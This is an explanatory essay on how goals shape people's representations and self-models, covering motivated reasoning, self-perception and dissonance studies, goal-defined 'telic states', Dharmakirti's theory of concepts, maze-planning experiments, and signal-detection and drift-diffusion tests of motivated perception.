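# Goal-Biased Representation and Distorted Self-Models

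## What goals, representations and self-models are

Goal-biased representation is any case in which what a system wants affects how it represents the world or itself. The system may be a person, an animal or anything else that pursues goals, though most of the research concerns people. Social psychologists have run experiments on it for decades, economists have modeled it, and philosophers and Buddhist teachers have argued over how deeply it affects the mind. The hardest cases involve a system's representation of itself.

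Suppose a student badly wants to be good at mathematics and scores 62 out of 100 on an exam where the class average was 58. The exam was harder than usual and she had slept poorly, but she had also happened to practise two of the questions the week before. Her score could be that of a gifted student on a bad day or an ordinary student on a good day.

The student's wish is a motivational state, which is a state such as a desire, fear or goal that makes her seek some outcomes and avoid others. Her opinion of how the exam went is a representation. Metzinger's (2008) *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* describes a representation as a state that is about something and often stands in for it. A representation is accurate if the thing is the way it is represented. If she thinks she beat most of the class, and she did, her opinion is accurate. Her wish is neither accurate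 nor inaccurate, because someone who wants to be good at mathematics and isn't has made no mistake. Metzinger calls representations of merely possible states simulations. A student who daydreams about collecting a prize is simulating, and she has made no mistake unless she treats the daydream as a forecast.

A self-model is a system's representation of itself. Metzinger describes it primarily as a working part of the organism, which uses it to coordinate the senses with movement and to control the body. He holds that parts of it can be active without being conscious. So the student may sign up for the hard course because she sees herself as a mathematician, even if she has never put that into words.

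### The layers of a self-model

The student can be right about her height and wrong about her talent, and different kinds of fact would settle the two.

The most basic layer of a self-model covers the body and its appearance. This layer can mostly be checked with rulers and cameras, but it can still be badly wrong, and some of its errors have nothing to do with what the person wants. Metzinger's example is the phantom limb, an arm or hand that people still feel after an amputation. Some patients seem to be able to move the phantom at will. Metzinger suggests that the brain keeps monitoring its own motor commands and gets no feedback from the missing limb to contradict them. Other patients feel that the phantom is paralysed. One of them, Philip, tried every morning to move his phantom arm out of an awkward position and could not, so his self-model included a missing arm in a state he did not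 want.

A person's self-image consists of her beliefs about her own traits, abilities and values. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) models it as a probability distribution over the possible values of a parameter θ, which stands for what she is really like in some respect, such as ability at mathematics. She does not know θ exactly, and her self-image is accurate to the degree that it puts its weight near the true value. In practice, the trait itself can be ambiguous. "Good at mathematics" may mean quick at calculation or able to find proofs, and no exam can settle whether a student is good at it until someone picks a meaning. The model also holds θ fixed, whereas a student's ability grows with practice, and confidence can keep her practising. A belief that was too high at the start of a school year may therefore be about right by the end.

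People can be wrong about their attitudes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she doesn't. Other people can check whether Kate trusts her mother by looking at how she has behaved over the years. Sensations are harder to check. Researchers can use brain scans to detect pain only after matching scans with people's own reports of pain, so the check on introspection itself depends on introspection. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the task of working out how far to rely on introspection the problem of calibration.

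A self-model also includes beliefs about one's reasons for acting. Say a student drops physics and explains that she needed the time for mathematics. Whether her explanation is true depends on what actually caused her to drop it, and on whether she would have kept physics if her marks in it had been better. A sincere but false account of one's reasons is a confabulation, whether or not there is a motive behind it.

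Her present situation is the easiest layer to understand. It includes whether the exam counts towards her final grade, how strong the class is and what the teacher thinks of her. These are ordinary facts about the world, and she could learn most of them by asking.

The remaining layer is the sense of being a self at all, someone who has the experiences and remains the same from one exam to the next. Philosophers dispute whether this sense is accurate, so anyone who calls it distorted must first show that it is false. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, René Descartes found certainty in the knowledge of his own current thoughts and concluded that his true self was an immaterial mind. Metzinger holds that selves do not exist, only the experience of being one, and the Buddhist teaching of no-self likewise denies that anyone can find a lasting, independent owner of experience.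 A student who feels that she is such an owner has an accurate self-model in this respect if Descartes is right, but she is mistaken, along with nearly everybody else, if Metzinger is right.

### Noise, missing detail and bias

Suppose the student stands at the 60th percentile of her year, ahead of 60 per cent of the others, and estimates her standing after each of four exams. If she guesses 52, 67, 57 and 64, every guess is wrong, but they average 60. Errors that scatter around the true value like this are noise. If she says only that she is in the top half, her claim is true but less detailed. If she guesses 70, 74, 66 and 74, every guess is too high, and they average 71. Errors that consistently lean in one direction are systematic bias, and the bias is wishful if it leans towards what she would like to be true. A single guess of 67 would not be evidence of bias, since the noisy guesses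 also included a 67.

A flattering bias in a self-estimate does not by itself prove that a wish caused it. Suppose the student starts with even odds that she is strong at mathematics, and that strong and ordinary students are equally likely to score 62 on such a paper. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, she multiplies her old odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods. The ratio is 1, so she should stay at 50 per cent. If her wish leads her to treat the mark as twice as likely to come from a strong student, she moves to odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If she treats three such marks this way, she reaches 8 to 1, or 89 per cent.

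A classmate might begin at 8 to 1 because his primary school teachers praised everybody. He reads the same three papers with no slant and also ends at 89 per cent. If both are ordinary students, they hold the same inflated belief, but only hers comes from wanting it to be true. Bénabou and Henkel point to models in which a wrong starting belief is enough to keep people in error for a long time. The people in these models take credit for their successes and blame outside factors for their failures, which looks just like vanity to an observer.

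### Wanting the right answer and wanting a particular answer

Not all motives lead to error. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the social psychologist Kunda (1990) used "motivation" to mean any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion.

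The student's wish to be good at mathematics concerns her ability, not her reading of the exam, so it does not fall under either heading yet, though it could lead to both goals. She needs to know where she lost marks if she wants to improve, but she needs 62 to be good news if she wants to feel like a mathematician tonight. Bénabou and Henkel list several reasons a high opinion of oneself can be worth having whether or not it is true: it is pleasant, it keeps up effort, and it makes it easier to convince others of one's qualities. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, argue that the desire for accuracy and the desire for a given answer can vary in strength independently, so she may well have both.

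To create an accuracy goal, experimenters make being wrong matter more without making any one answer more attractive. They might tell participants to expect to justify their judgements to others. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, people who expected this relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Philip Tetlock found that the warning worked when people received it before seeing the information, but not when they received it afterwards, just before judging. This suggests that the goal affects how people take in information, not only how cautiously they state their judgements. Trying to be accurate can also backfire. In a study by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people who expected to justify themselves were more inclined than others to let irrelevant details weaken their predictions.

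According to Kunda, people with a directional goal still try to be reasonable. They draw the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. But the goal biases their search for that justification. A student who wants to believe she is good at mathematics remembers the algebra test she aced and not the two she failed, and perhaps adds a theory that her stubbornness suits her to the subject. She does not notice that she would have remembered other things if she had wanted to believe the opposite.

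Kunda, Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong found results consistent with this in their own experiments. They led some extraverts and introverts to believe that extraversion was beneficial, and others to believe that introversion was. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the better trait, but the extraverts always rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In a related study, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall their own introverted behaviour. Kunda took these results to mean that people search their real memories selectively, and that what they find limits how far they can change their view of themselves.

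The limit looks solid, but the evidence for selective memory as the mechanism is weaker. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people remembered welcome information better than unwelcome information, but the effect was small and varied a good deal between studies. They see clearer evidence in how people evaluate information once it is in front of them. They also note that motivated reasoning seems to flourish where the information is ambiguous. For example, the student could find a favorable interpretation of a mark of 62 but not of a mark of 12.

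### Learning about oneself from one's own behaviour

The social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory that people infer their own attitudes partly as an outside observer would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. On this theory, they rely on such inferences most when their inner cues are weak or ambiguous. For example, a student who notices that she spent Saturday on a problem sheet nobody assigned might conclude that she likes mathematics. She wouldn't conclude this if her father had made her do it. A person's wishes could bias such an inference more easily than they could bias direct knowledge of the attitude.

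Some philosophers hold a similar view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Krista Lawlor, in which a woman standing by her son's crib finds the words "have another" going through her head. To learn whether she wants another child or is only daydreaming, she imagines a newborn in her arms and notices that it makes her happy. Critics reply that a rational person has direct access to her own attitudes, without inference, or that someone who has to interpret herself to learn her attitudes is alienated from them.

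If Bem is even partly right, a self-model is open to bias at the same points as any other inference. The student has to decide which behaviour to count, how much of it to attribute to circumstances, and how much is enough. She can bias each of these decisions without inventing anything, for example by counting this Saturday's problem sheet but not the three idle Saturdays before it. But self-inference doesn't by itself cause wishful bias, because Bem's theory includes no motive, and a person with no stake in the answer would go through the same steps.

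People who write an essay against their own view tend to report afterwards that their view has moved towards the essay. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether motive or inference explains this shift. According to cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957, the motive is discomfort, and people change a belief to relieve the unpleasantness of acting against it. Bem instead proposed that people observe themselves arguing for a position and infer that they cannot be so opposed to it. Kunda rejected this as a full explanation, because the shift depends on an unease that people cannot attribute to another source. However, the early studies behind that finding were small, with around 20 people in each group.

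The two theories make opposite predictions about what happens when people are reminded of their original view. Dissonance theory predicts a larger shift in view because the reminder sharpens the conflict, while Bem's theory predicts a smaller one because the reminder strengthens the inner cue. Greenwald (1975) argued that even experiments of this sort could not decide between the theories.

The largest test so far has not settled the question either. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees or a similarly unpopular policy. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse, told a second group to write, and gave a third group a neutral topic. Many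 dissonance researchers had considered free choice essential to the effect.

| Group | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| Unpopular essay, free to refuse | 1.00 |
| Unpopular essay, under instruction | 0.97 |
| Neutral essay, free to refuse | 0.47 |

Writing the essay shifted people's attitudes, and reminding them that they had a choice made no difference. People who wrote the unpopular essay also felt more conflicted, which Vaidis and colleagues count against Bem, whose theory involves no discomfort. That argument seems weaker than it looks, because among writers who were free to refuse, those who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy. The discomfort also did not account for the shift. The writers may have inferred their attitudes from what they had done, as Bem proposed, and felt discomfort that did not cause the shift. Or they may have persuaded themselves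 with their own arguments, which Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the same data according to how free people said they had felt. Only those who reported high freedom had shifted their views towards the unpopular essay's position. This suggests that choice matters after all, but nobody had assigned these people to feel free, and those who already half agreed with the policy may have felt freer. Even if choice does matter, that would not settle the dispute, because Bem also treats an essay written freely as better evidence of the writer's views than one written on orders.

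### Four questions to ask of any alleged case

The student tells everyone that 62 was a good result and that she is clearly a mathematician. Whether this is a case of a goal distorting a self-model depends on four questions:

1. Is there an error?
2. Does the error have a direction?
3. Did a motive cause it?
4. Does it reach the self-model, or only the report?

A judgment can be called an error only if there is a correct answer to compare it with, and Hutmacher and colleagues complain that in many studies nobody can say what an unbiased answer would have been. For example, no point on a rating scale is the correct rating of how convincing an argument is. The student's prediction of "a good result" can't be checked either, but if she predicts 80 on the next paper, she can be wrong. To tell whether her errors lean in one direction, an investigator needs many such predictions, from her or from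 students like her.

The motive is usually the hardest part to establish, because people so often already believe what they want to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an attempt by Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto to separate the two. Participants stated what they believed about a policy and what they wanted, then judged the methods of a fictitious study. Some knew the study's results and some did not. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias, but an earlier wish may have produced the belief. Giving people a motive at random, as in the extraversion experiments, avoids this problem. Even in those experiments, though, a student who knew that she did well academically might have inferred, without wishing it to be true, that she probably had whatever trait leads to success.

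The student may be telling her parents that she did well while privately thinking that she scraped through. That would be response bias, a change in what she says but not in how she sees herself. The course she signs up for when nobody is watching is better evidence of how she sees herself than what she says at dinner. It is still imperfect evidence because, as Bénabou and Henkel point out, people also make private choices to reassure themselves about who they are.

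## Representing what matters versus believing what is wanted

A goal can affect what people represent without making them wrong about anything. A climber who wants to reach a summit the next day memorises the mountain's crevasses and steep sections and ignores the flowers. A botanist would do the reverse, and neither needs to believe anything false about the mountain.

In selection by relevance, a system represents the differences that matter to its goal and leaves out the rest. An investigator can detect this by changing the goal and checking whether the system then tracks different things. The investigator has to compare beliefs with facts to detect wishful bias, where errors lean towards what the system wants to be true.

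People can represent only what matters to their goals without believing what they want to be true, and vice versa. A climber may ignore the flowers on a mountain but remember the crevasse across her favourite route, even though she didn't want to find one there. Another may notice everything on the mountain, including the flowers, and still expect to reach the top two hours sooner than she will.

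### Goals as a way of grouping experiences

Engineers who build learning systems usually give them a description of the situation and, separately, a way to score it. A chess program, for example, receives the positions of the pieces and a score of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that in people and animals the description and the scoring both come from the goal. Someone crossing a busy road needs to know whether the pedestrian signal is green, while someone hailing a taxi there needs to know which cars are taxis and whether they are free.

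In this theory, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, such as seeing a junction, turning left and smelling food. The same behaviour can lead to different experiences on different days, so the theory uses probability distributions over experiences. A goal is a preference ordering over these distributions, so for any two, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. A telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a group of distributions that are equally good for the goal.

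Suppose a man can walk from his home to the park by six routes. If he only wants to get to the park, all six are equally good and belong to a single telic state. If he also wants a coffee on the way, the routes that pass his favourite café are better than the ones that don't, so the six routes now form two telic states. The streets haven't changed, but he has to track a difference between the routes that he could previously ignore. If he stops wanting coffee, the two states merge again.

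The formal definition covers uncertain outcomes as well. Write an experience as h = o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ, where each o is an observation and each a is an action. Let H be the set of all finite experiences, and Δ(H) the set of all probability distributions over them. For a given goal, A ≽ B means that the agent finds distribution A at least as good as distribution B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the agent finds them equally good, which is written A ∼ B. Every distribution is as good as itself. If A is as good as B, then B is as good as A, and if B is also as good as C, then A is as good as C. A relation with these three properties always divides a set into groups that don't overlap. The telic states are those groups:

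S = Δ(H) / ∼

Two distributions are hardly ever exactly equally good, so Amir and colleagues allow an agent to ignore small differences. This causes a problem for the definition. Suppose that, because of queues at the café, three routes give the man a 90, 94 and 98 per cent chance of reaching the park with a coffee. If he ignores differences of up to 5 points, the first route is equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first is not equivalent to the third, so the routes no longer fall into separate groups. Fixed cut-offs avoid this problem, and Amir and colleagues use them in one of their worked examples.

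The grouping involves no wishful thinking. The man's wish for coffee gives him a reason to keep track of the café, but it doesn't make him expect the café to be open. His estimate of how likely it is to be open is part of his model of the environment. Amir and colleagues treat that model as fixed and leave aside how an agent learns it, though they accept that it is usually imperfect. If he expects the café to be open on a Sunday because he longs for a coffee, his mistake is in that model, a part of the theory they have not developed. Some other formal models do build the goal into the probabilities by treating wanted outcomes as likely.

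There is little direct evidence so far that animals form telic states. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, applied an earlier version of the theory to rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells. At any given time, one well gave either more sugar water or a shorter wait. The researchers worked out which goal best fitted each rat's choices. Larger amounts and shorter waits carried more weight for the rats than for simulated animals that chose at random, while a preference for the right or left well did not. This shows that rats want more sugar water and want it sooner, but not that they group their experiences by goal, which the analysis assumes.

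### Dharmakīrti on why things fall under one concept

Amir and colleagues took their idea from Dharmakīrti, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of the sixth or seventh century. As they summarise him, only particular things, such as the cup on this table, are real. A thirsty person groups objects as cups because any of them would help her drink, and there is no deeper similarity between them.

Scholars of Dharmakīrti confirm much of this summary. Prueitt (2023), in *Apoha*, explains that for Dharmakīrti every real thing is unique, but a creature that treated everything as unique could never learn from experience. It would have no reason to approach anything, because it would never recognize anything as similar to what it had met before. So living beings treat things as the same when such things have had the same effect on their goals in the past. They do this by ignoring differences (*apoha* is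 Sanskrit for "exclusion"). Someone who wants milk can ignore the differences between cows, as long as they all give milk.

One thing can therefore fall under several concepts. Dharmakīrti's example is a dead body in a graveyard. An ascetic who has come to meditate on death sees it as a corpse, and a dog sees it as food. According to Prueitt, both judgements are correct, because the body can support the meditation and can feed the dog. Dharmakīrti concludes that neither concept is part of the body itself.

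Scholars are more cautious about claiming that goals settle what things are than the summary by Amir and colleagues might suggest. Dharmakīrti's test of whether something is real is *arthakriyā*, which John Dunne translates as "telic function" in *Foundations of Dharmakīrti's Philosophy* (2004). Some modern scholars have taken the term to mean that a thing is whatever people use it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dharmakīrti* reject this reading because Dharmakīrti also applies the term to seeds that produce sprouts. They take it to mean the power to cause an effect, whether or not the effect matters to anybody.

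On that reading, a person's goal affects which of a thing's powers she pays attention to, but not which powers it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011) discusses another of Dharmakīrti's examples, in which several plants relieve fever, but each works in its own way, and they share no property that would explain why they all work. A person with a fever has a good reason to group them together. But if she adds a useless plant because it is the only one in her garden, she has made a mistake through wishful thinking.

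Dharmakīrti thinks every concept involves an error because it treats different things as the same, but this error isn't wishful. A farmer gains nothing by overlooking the differences between two animals when she calls them both cows. She would be fooling herself if she counted a bull among her milk cows because she wanted more milk. Dharmakīrti's contemporaries discussed distortion by strong feeling separately. According to Dunne, Indian theorists of knowledge generally held that intense anger or lust distorts every cognition that occurs with it. They discussed this alongside bodily defects such as jaundice, which they believed made white shells look yellow.

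### What people remember of a maze

Experiments on planning provide better evidence of selection than the rats do. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked people to move a dot through mazes on a screen. They began with a model of how an ideal planner with limited mental resources would simplify such a maze. The planner chooses which obstacles to think about, and the value of each choice is

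value = U − C

where U measures how well the resulting plan works in the real maze and C is the number of obstacles the planner has to keep in mind. Each step through the maze costs one point. If thinking about an obstacle saves three steps, it is worth the one point it adds to C. If an obstacle makes no difference to the route, the planner does better to leave it out.

In the first experiment, 161 people each went through 12 mazes with seven movable obstacles in each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles into those the model would probably include and those it would probably leave out. People tended to report more awareness of the first group, with an effect size of 0.52, which is large by the usual convention.

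Awareness ratings are self-reports, so the researchers also tested memory. After each maze, they showed 78 people two obstacles and asked which one had been in it. Some obstacles in these mazes lay far from the best route but still mattered to the plan, for example because they blocked a tempting alternative. The model predicted which obstacles people would recognise, even after the researchers controlled for distance from the route.

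People might have remembered these obstacles simply from looking at the maze or moving through it. To check, the researchers had 88 other people look at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing a task that required no planning. Another 80 followed a trail of breadcrumbs along the paths that earlier participants had taken. After the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered, the model still helped explain what the planners remembered. In another version of the experiment, people saw an obstacle only when they moved the mouse over it, and the model predicted which ones they would look at.

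People remembered obstacles that blocked a good route better than irrelevant ones. Wishful bias should have made the blocking obstacles the easiest to forget, because they are bad news for someone who wants to get through the maze quickly. People therefore seem to have selected what to remember by relevance, without wishful bias. But this is weak evidence that people resist wishful bias in general, because they had little at stake in the maze and the experiments were not designed to measure such bias.

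Ho and colleagues did not claim to know how people find a good simplification. Their program tried every possible one, so a maze with seven obstacles required planning with 128 versions of the maze. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that this takes more work than thinking about all seven obstacles. They propose that people start imagining a route and look a little way ahead as they go. When people notice something in the way, they add it to their mental picture, and they may forget it once they no longer need it.

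Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine earlier experiments. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's behaviour in three of them, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Experiment | Just-in-time model | Ho and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Looking with the mouse, first version | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Looking with the mouse, second version | 0.95 | 0.74 |

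The memory results barely distinguish the two models, but the mouse results clearly favour the newer one. If the newer model is right, people represent what matters to the plan they are currently imagining, which may not be everything that matters to their goal. Someone who happens to think of the left-hand route first may never notice what lies on the right, even if the right-hand route is shorter. She leaves out something relevant because of which route she thought of first, not because of any wish.

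### When leaving something out becomes a mistake

A selective representation, such as a group of six routes, can't be true or false in itself, but people use it to draw conclusions and to act. If the man puts a street in his coffee group and the café there closed last year, he is wrong about that street.

Leaving something out of a representation can also amount to a claim about it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which applies the approach of Ho and colleagues to driving, defines the usefulness of a simplified scene as the value of acting "as if" it were the real one. A driver who ignores a parked car may have no opinion about whether the lane is clear, but if she steers straight down it, she is relying on it being clear.

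One natural answer is that a selective representation becomes false when someone uses it for a new purpose. Suppose the climber is now high on the mountain, four hours from the summit, and the descent will take another three. She thinks of her body only as a means of reaching the summit, so she monitors it only closely enough to tell whether it will get her there.

| Strength she has left | Can she reach the summit? | Can she reach it and get back down? |
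|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | No | No |
| 6 hours | Yes | No |
| 9 hours | Yes | Yes |

Six hours of strength are as good as nine for reaching the summit, so her self-model represents both as "strong enough". She has six. Her belief that she is strong enough is true of the ascent, but she will be wrong if she relies on it to decide whether the whole climb is safe. She has started to stumble, and she could have learned from this that she has less than nine hours left, but she hasn't been watching for signs like that.

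The answer works for this case, but a new purpose doesn't always lead to a mistake. The climber might realise that she has only considered the way up, and conclude that she doesn't know whether she can get down. Her self-model would be just as incomplete, but she would not believe anything false.

Mistakes can also happen when the purpose stays the same. Ho and colleagues describe someone who plans to pull a coffee table across a living room but leaves the couch out of the plan and stumbles over it, so the plan fails at the task it was made for. The climber's self-model would fail in the same way if she believed she was strong enough to reach the summit but had only three hours of strength left and collapsed an hour below it.

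People go wrong when their conclusion depends on a difference they have left out. A grouping is safe for a question if the answer is the same for everything in the group. The climber can ignore the difference between six hours and nine when she asks whether she can reach the summit, because the answer is the same for both, but not when she asks whether she can get back down, because the answers differ. A new purpose is risky because it raises new questions, and the old grouping may not be safe for them.

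Self-models seem especially open to this kind of mistake. People can forget a maze once they are out of it, but the climber relies on much the same picture of her body when she climbs, when she rests and when she decides whether to turn back. Reusing that picture doesn't by itself make it inaccurate, because she might use it only to answer questions it has enough information for.

She might also get down safely because the wind drops and the descent takes two hours instead of three. She would then have been right that she could do it, but only by luck. Dharmakīrti would not have called this knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a judgement must be formed reliably as well as turn out to be successful.

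The climber's mistake about the descent matches what she wants to be true, but that doesn't make it wishful thinking. A more anxious climber might watch only for signs of weakness, overlook how much strength she had left, and turn back from a summit she badly wanted and could have reached. Selection would have misled her too, but toward a conclusion she didn't want.

A companion could help tell the two explanations apart by pointing out that the first climber is stumbling. If she just hadn't been keeping track, she should now lower her estimate of her strength. If she blames the loose rocks but takes every good stretch as proof that she is fresh, wishful bias is the more likely explanation. She may also have avoided checking because she was afraid of what she would find. Relevance can't explain her failure to check, because exhaustion could stop her from reaching the summit as well as getting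 down.

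## Whether motivation changes what is seen or only what is reported

The climber who blames loose rocks for her stumbling may see the rocks as looser than they are, which would be a perceptual bias. Or she may see them accurately and only say that they are loose, which would be a response bias. Psychologists have tried to tell the two apart since the 1940s, usually with coins, ambiguous drawings and moving dots, and only occasionally with pictures of the participants themselves.

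### Coins, letters and seals

In 1947, Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman asked children to adjust a beam of light until it was the size of a coin. Poorer children made the light larger than richer children did, and Bruner and Goodman took this to mean that money looks larger to people who need it more. They belonged to the New Look movement, which held that people's needs and values help shape what they perceive. Other New Look psychologists found that people were slow to report troubling words, and concluded that people resist recognizing anything threatening.

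Balcetis and Dunning (2006), in *See What You Want to See*, recount critics' objections to these studies. Poorer children may have been less familiar with coins, or may have misremembered their size. People might recognise a rude word at once but need a moment to get over the embarrassment of saying it. Troubling words also tend to be less familiar, which alone could slow people down. By the end of the 1950s, most psychologists had dropped the question.

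Balcetis and Dunning returned to this question with drawings that people can see in two ways. In their first experiment, each student sat in front of fresh orange juice and a chunky, foul-smelling green smoothie, and a computer was to decide which one the student would drink. For some students, a letter meant juice and a number meant the smoothie. For the rest, it was the reverse. The computer then showed for 400 milliseconds a figure that could be a B or a 13, and appeared to crash. Of the 50 students who told the experimenter which character they had seen, 41 named the one that would get them the juice.

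The students might have been lying about what they saw. To check, Balcetis and Dunning showed 28 other students a clear B or a clear 13, and all of them reported it correctly, even when that meant drinking the smoothie. So students don't misreport a character they see clearly, but they may when they are unsure, because someone who has glimpsed a shape that might be a B can say "13" without feeling that she is lying.

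The next drawing could be seen as a horse or a seal (later researchers call it the seal-donkey figure), and the animal determined whether students ate sweets or half-liquid canned beans. Of the students who hoped for a horse, 67 per cent saw one, compared with 27 per cent of those who hoped for a seal. Which animal was valuable made little difference to other students who played the same game with nothing at stake. Among them, 65 per cent saw a horse when the horse was valuable, and 70 per cent did when the seal was.

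Balcetis and Dunning also looked for evidence that did not depend on what students said. They used a hidden camera to record whether students looked first at a box marked "farm animal" or one marked "sea creature" after the drawing had gone. Of those hoping for a farm animal, 63 per cent looked first at the farm animal box, compared with 31 per cent of those hoping for a sea creature. But the boxes appeared a second and a half after the drawing did, and students had to click on one as fast as they could, so the first glance may have been the start of their answer.

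Another experiment, described in The Psychologist, tested whether students had noticed both animals and picked the convenient one. After the drawing appeared, the computer again seemed to crash, and the experimenter said she had mixed up the drinks. Students who had been hoping for a farm animal now had reason to say they had seen a sea creature. Balcetis and Dunning concluded that students had been aware of only one animal, usually the one they wanted while they were looking. This is good evidence that students didn't invent their answers afterwards, but weaker evidence about perception, because a student could have settled on an answer as soon as she saw the drawing.

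In 2016, Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that nobody had yet shown that wishes, beliefs or other thoughts change perception itself. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) write in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* that such critics blame flaws in the experiments, including participants' readiness to give the answer that the experimenter seems to expect. Firestone and Scholl also set aside changes in attention. They compare these to closing one's eyes, which changes what a person sees but doesn't mean that her wishes affect how her visual system works.

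### Why counting errors cannot settle it

Football fans' disagreements about offside decisions raise the same problem. An attacker is offside, roughly, if he is too close to the opponents' goal when a teammate passes him the ball. In *The impact of team preferences on soccer offside judgments in laypersons*, Wühr, Fasold and Memmert (2020) briefly showed pictures of attacks to supporters of two rival German clubs. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give each answer.

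If a fan calls an offside player offside, that is a hit. If she calls a legal player offside, that is a false alarm. Write H for the proportion of offside players she calls offside and F for the proportion of legal players she calls offside. Her sensitivity d′ and her criterion c are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 69 per cent becomes about 0.5 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that she is better at telling offside from legal positions. A higher c means that she needs more convincing before she says "offside". Suppose that her answers come out like this:

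| Attacker plays for | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral team | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Her own team | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The rival team | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The fan judges all three teams equally well, but she gives her own team the benefit of the doubt and judges the rival harshly. Wühr and colleagues concluded that real fans' preferences also appeared as a shift in criterion, although an unexpected effect of shirt colour complicated their first experiment.

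The fan's numbers could also come from biased perception, even though psychologists often call c "response bias", which suggests that she sees every attack accurately and only calls it differently. Suppose that each attack gives her an impression of how far offside the player is. These impressions average 0 for legal players and 1 for offside players, and in both cases they vary from one attack to the next with a standard deviation of 1. With a neutral team, she says "offside" whenever the impression is above 0.5, which produces the 69 and 31 per cent in the table.

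For her own team, she might raise the cut-off to 1. Half of the impressions from offside players are above 1, and so are 16 per cent of those from legal players. Alternatively, she might keep the cut-off at 0.5 while her hopes make each of her own players look half a unit less offside. The averages are then −0.5 for legal players and 0.5 for offside ones, and again 16 per cent of the legal players and half of the offside ones are above the cut-off. Her answers are the same in both cases, so counting them cannot show whether she raised the cut-off or saw her players differently.

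### What the timing of answers adds

Some researchers have tried to tell these two explanations apart by also measuring how long people take to answer. They use drift-diffusion models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence bit by bit until she has enough for one answer or the other.

Suppose that someone has to say whether a blurry picture is a face or a scene, and the picture is an even mixture of the two. She starts at 0. Each bit of evidence moves her one step towards "face" or one step towards "scene", with equal chances, and she answers when she is ten steps from 0 in either direction. She will say "face" half the time. There are two simple ways to make her say it 60 per cent of the time:

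| Change | Says "face" | Average steps before "face" | Average steps before "scene" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She starts two steps closer to "face" | 60% | 85 | 112 |
| 51% of the steps go towards "face" | 60% | 99 | 99 |

Researchers usually read a change in the starting point as response bias, because the person is leaning towards an answer before she sees anything. They read a change in the drift, the average direction of the steps, as perceptual bias, because the evidence seems to favour one answer. The two changes produce the same proportion of answers but different response times, so researchers can tell them apart by fitting a model to both the answers and the times.

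In 2019, Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues fitted models of this kind to the answers of 30 people in a brain scanner. The participants judged whether blended pictures contained more face or more scene and earned 10 cents for each correct answer. In some rounds, a supposed teammate bet 40 cents on what each picture would be before it appeared, and the participants won or lost the same amount as the teammate. In other rounds, an opponent made the bet, and the participants lost money if the opponent was right. The bets paid out according to what the picture really contained, so the participants had a reason to want a face or a scene but could only lose money by letting this affect their answers.

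Motivation affected participants' answers, and those with the strongest bias earned the least. The best-fitting model included changes in both the starting point and the drift. Leaving out the change in drift made the fit much worse, while leaving out the change in starting point made it only slightly worse.

Leong and colleagues recognised that this was not enough to prove a perceptual bias. If someone's inclination to say "face" grows while she looks at the picture, the model will show a change in drift even though she sees the picture accurately. So they used brain scans to train a program to tell, from activity in the visual areas, whether a person was looking at an ordinary photograph of a face or of a scene. When they applied it to the blended pictures, its estimates leaned towards whatever the person wanted to see. The lean was stronger in people with a larger change in drift. The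 change in starting point was associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating reward, which was more active before the picture appeared.

This is the best evidence for a real perceptual bias, but it is not conclusive. The lean in the visual areas was modest overall and clear only in the half of participants whose answers were most biased. Each picture also stayed on the screen for up to four seconds, long enough for about a dozen eye movements. If people who hoped for a face spent more of that time looking at its eyes, their visual areas would receive more information about the face, and the program would detect this even if they processed the information without bias. Regions that help direct attention and eye movements were in fact more active when people gave the answer they wanted.

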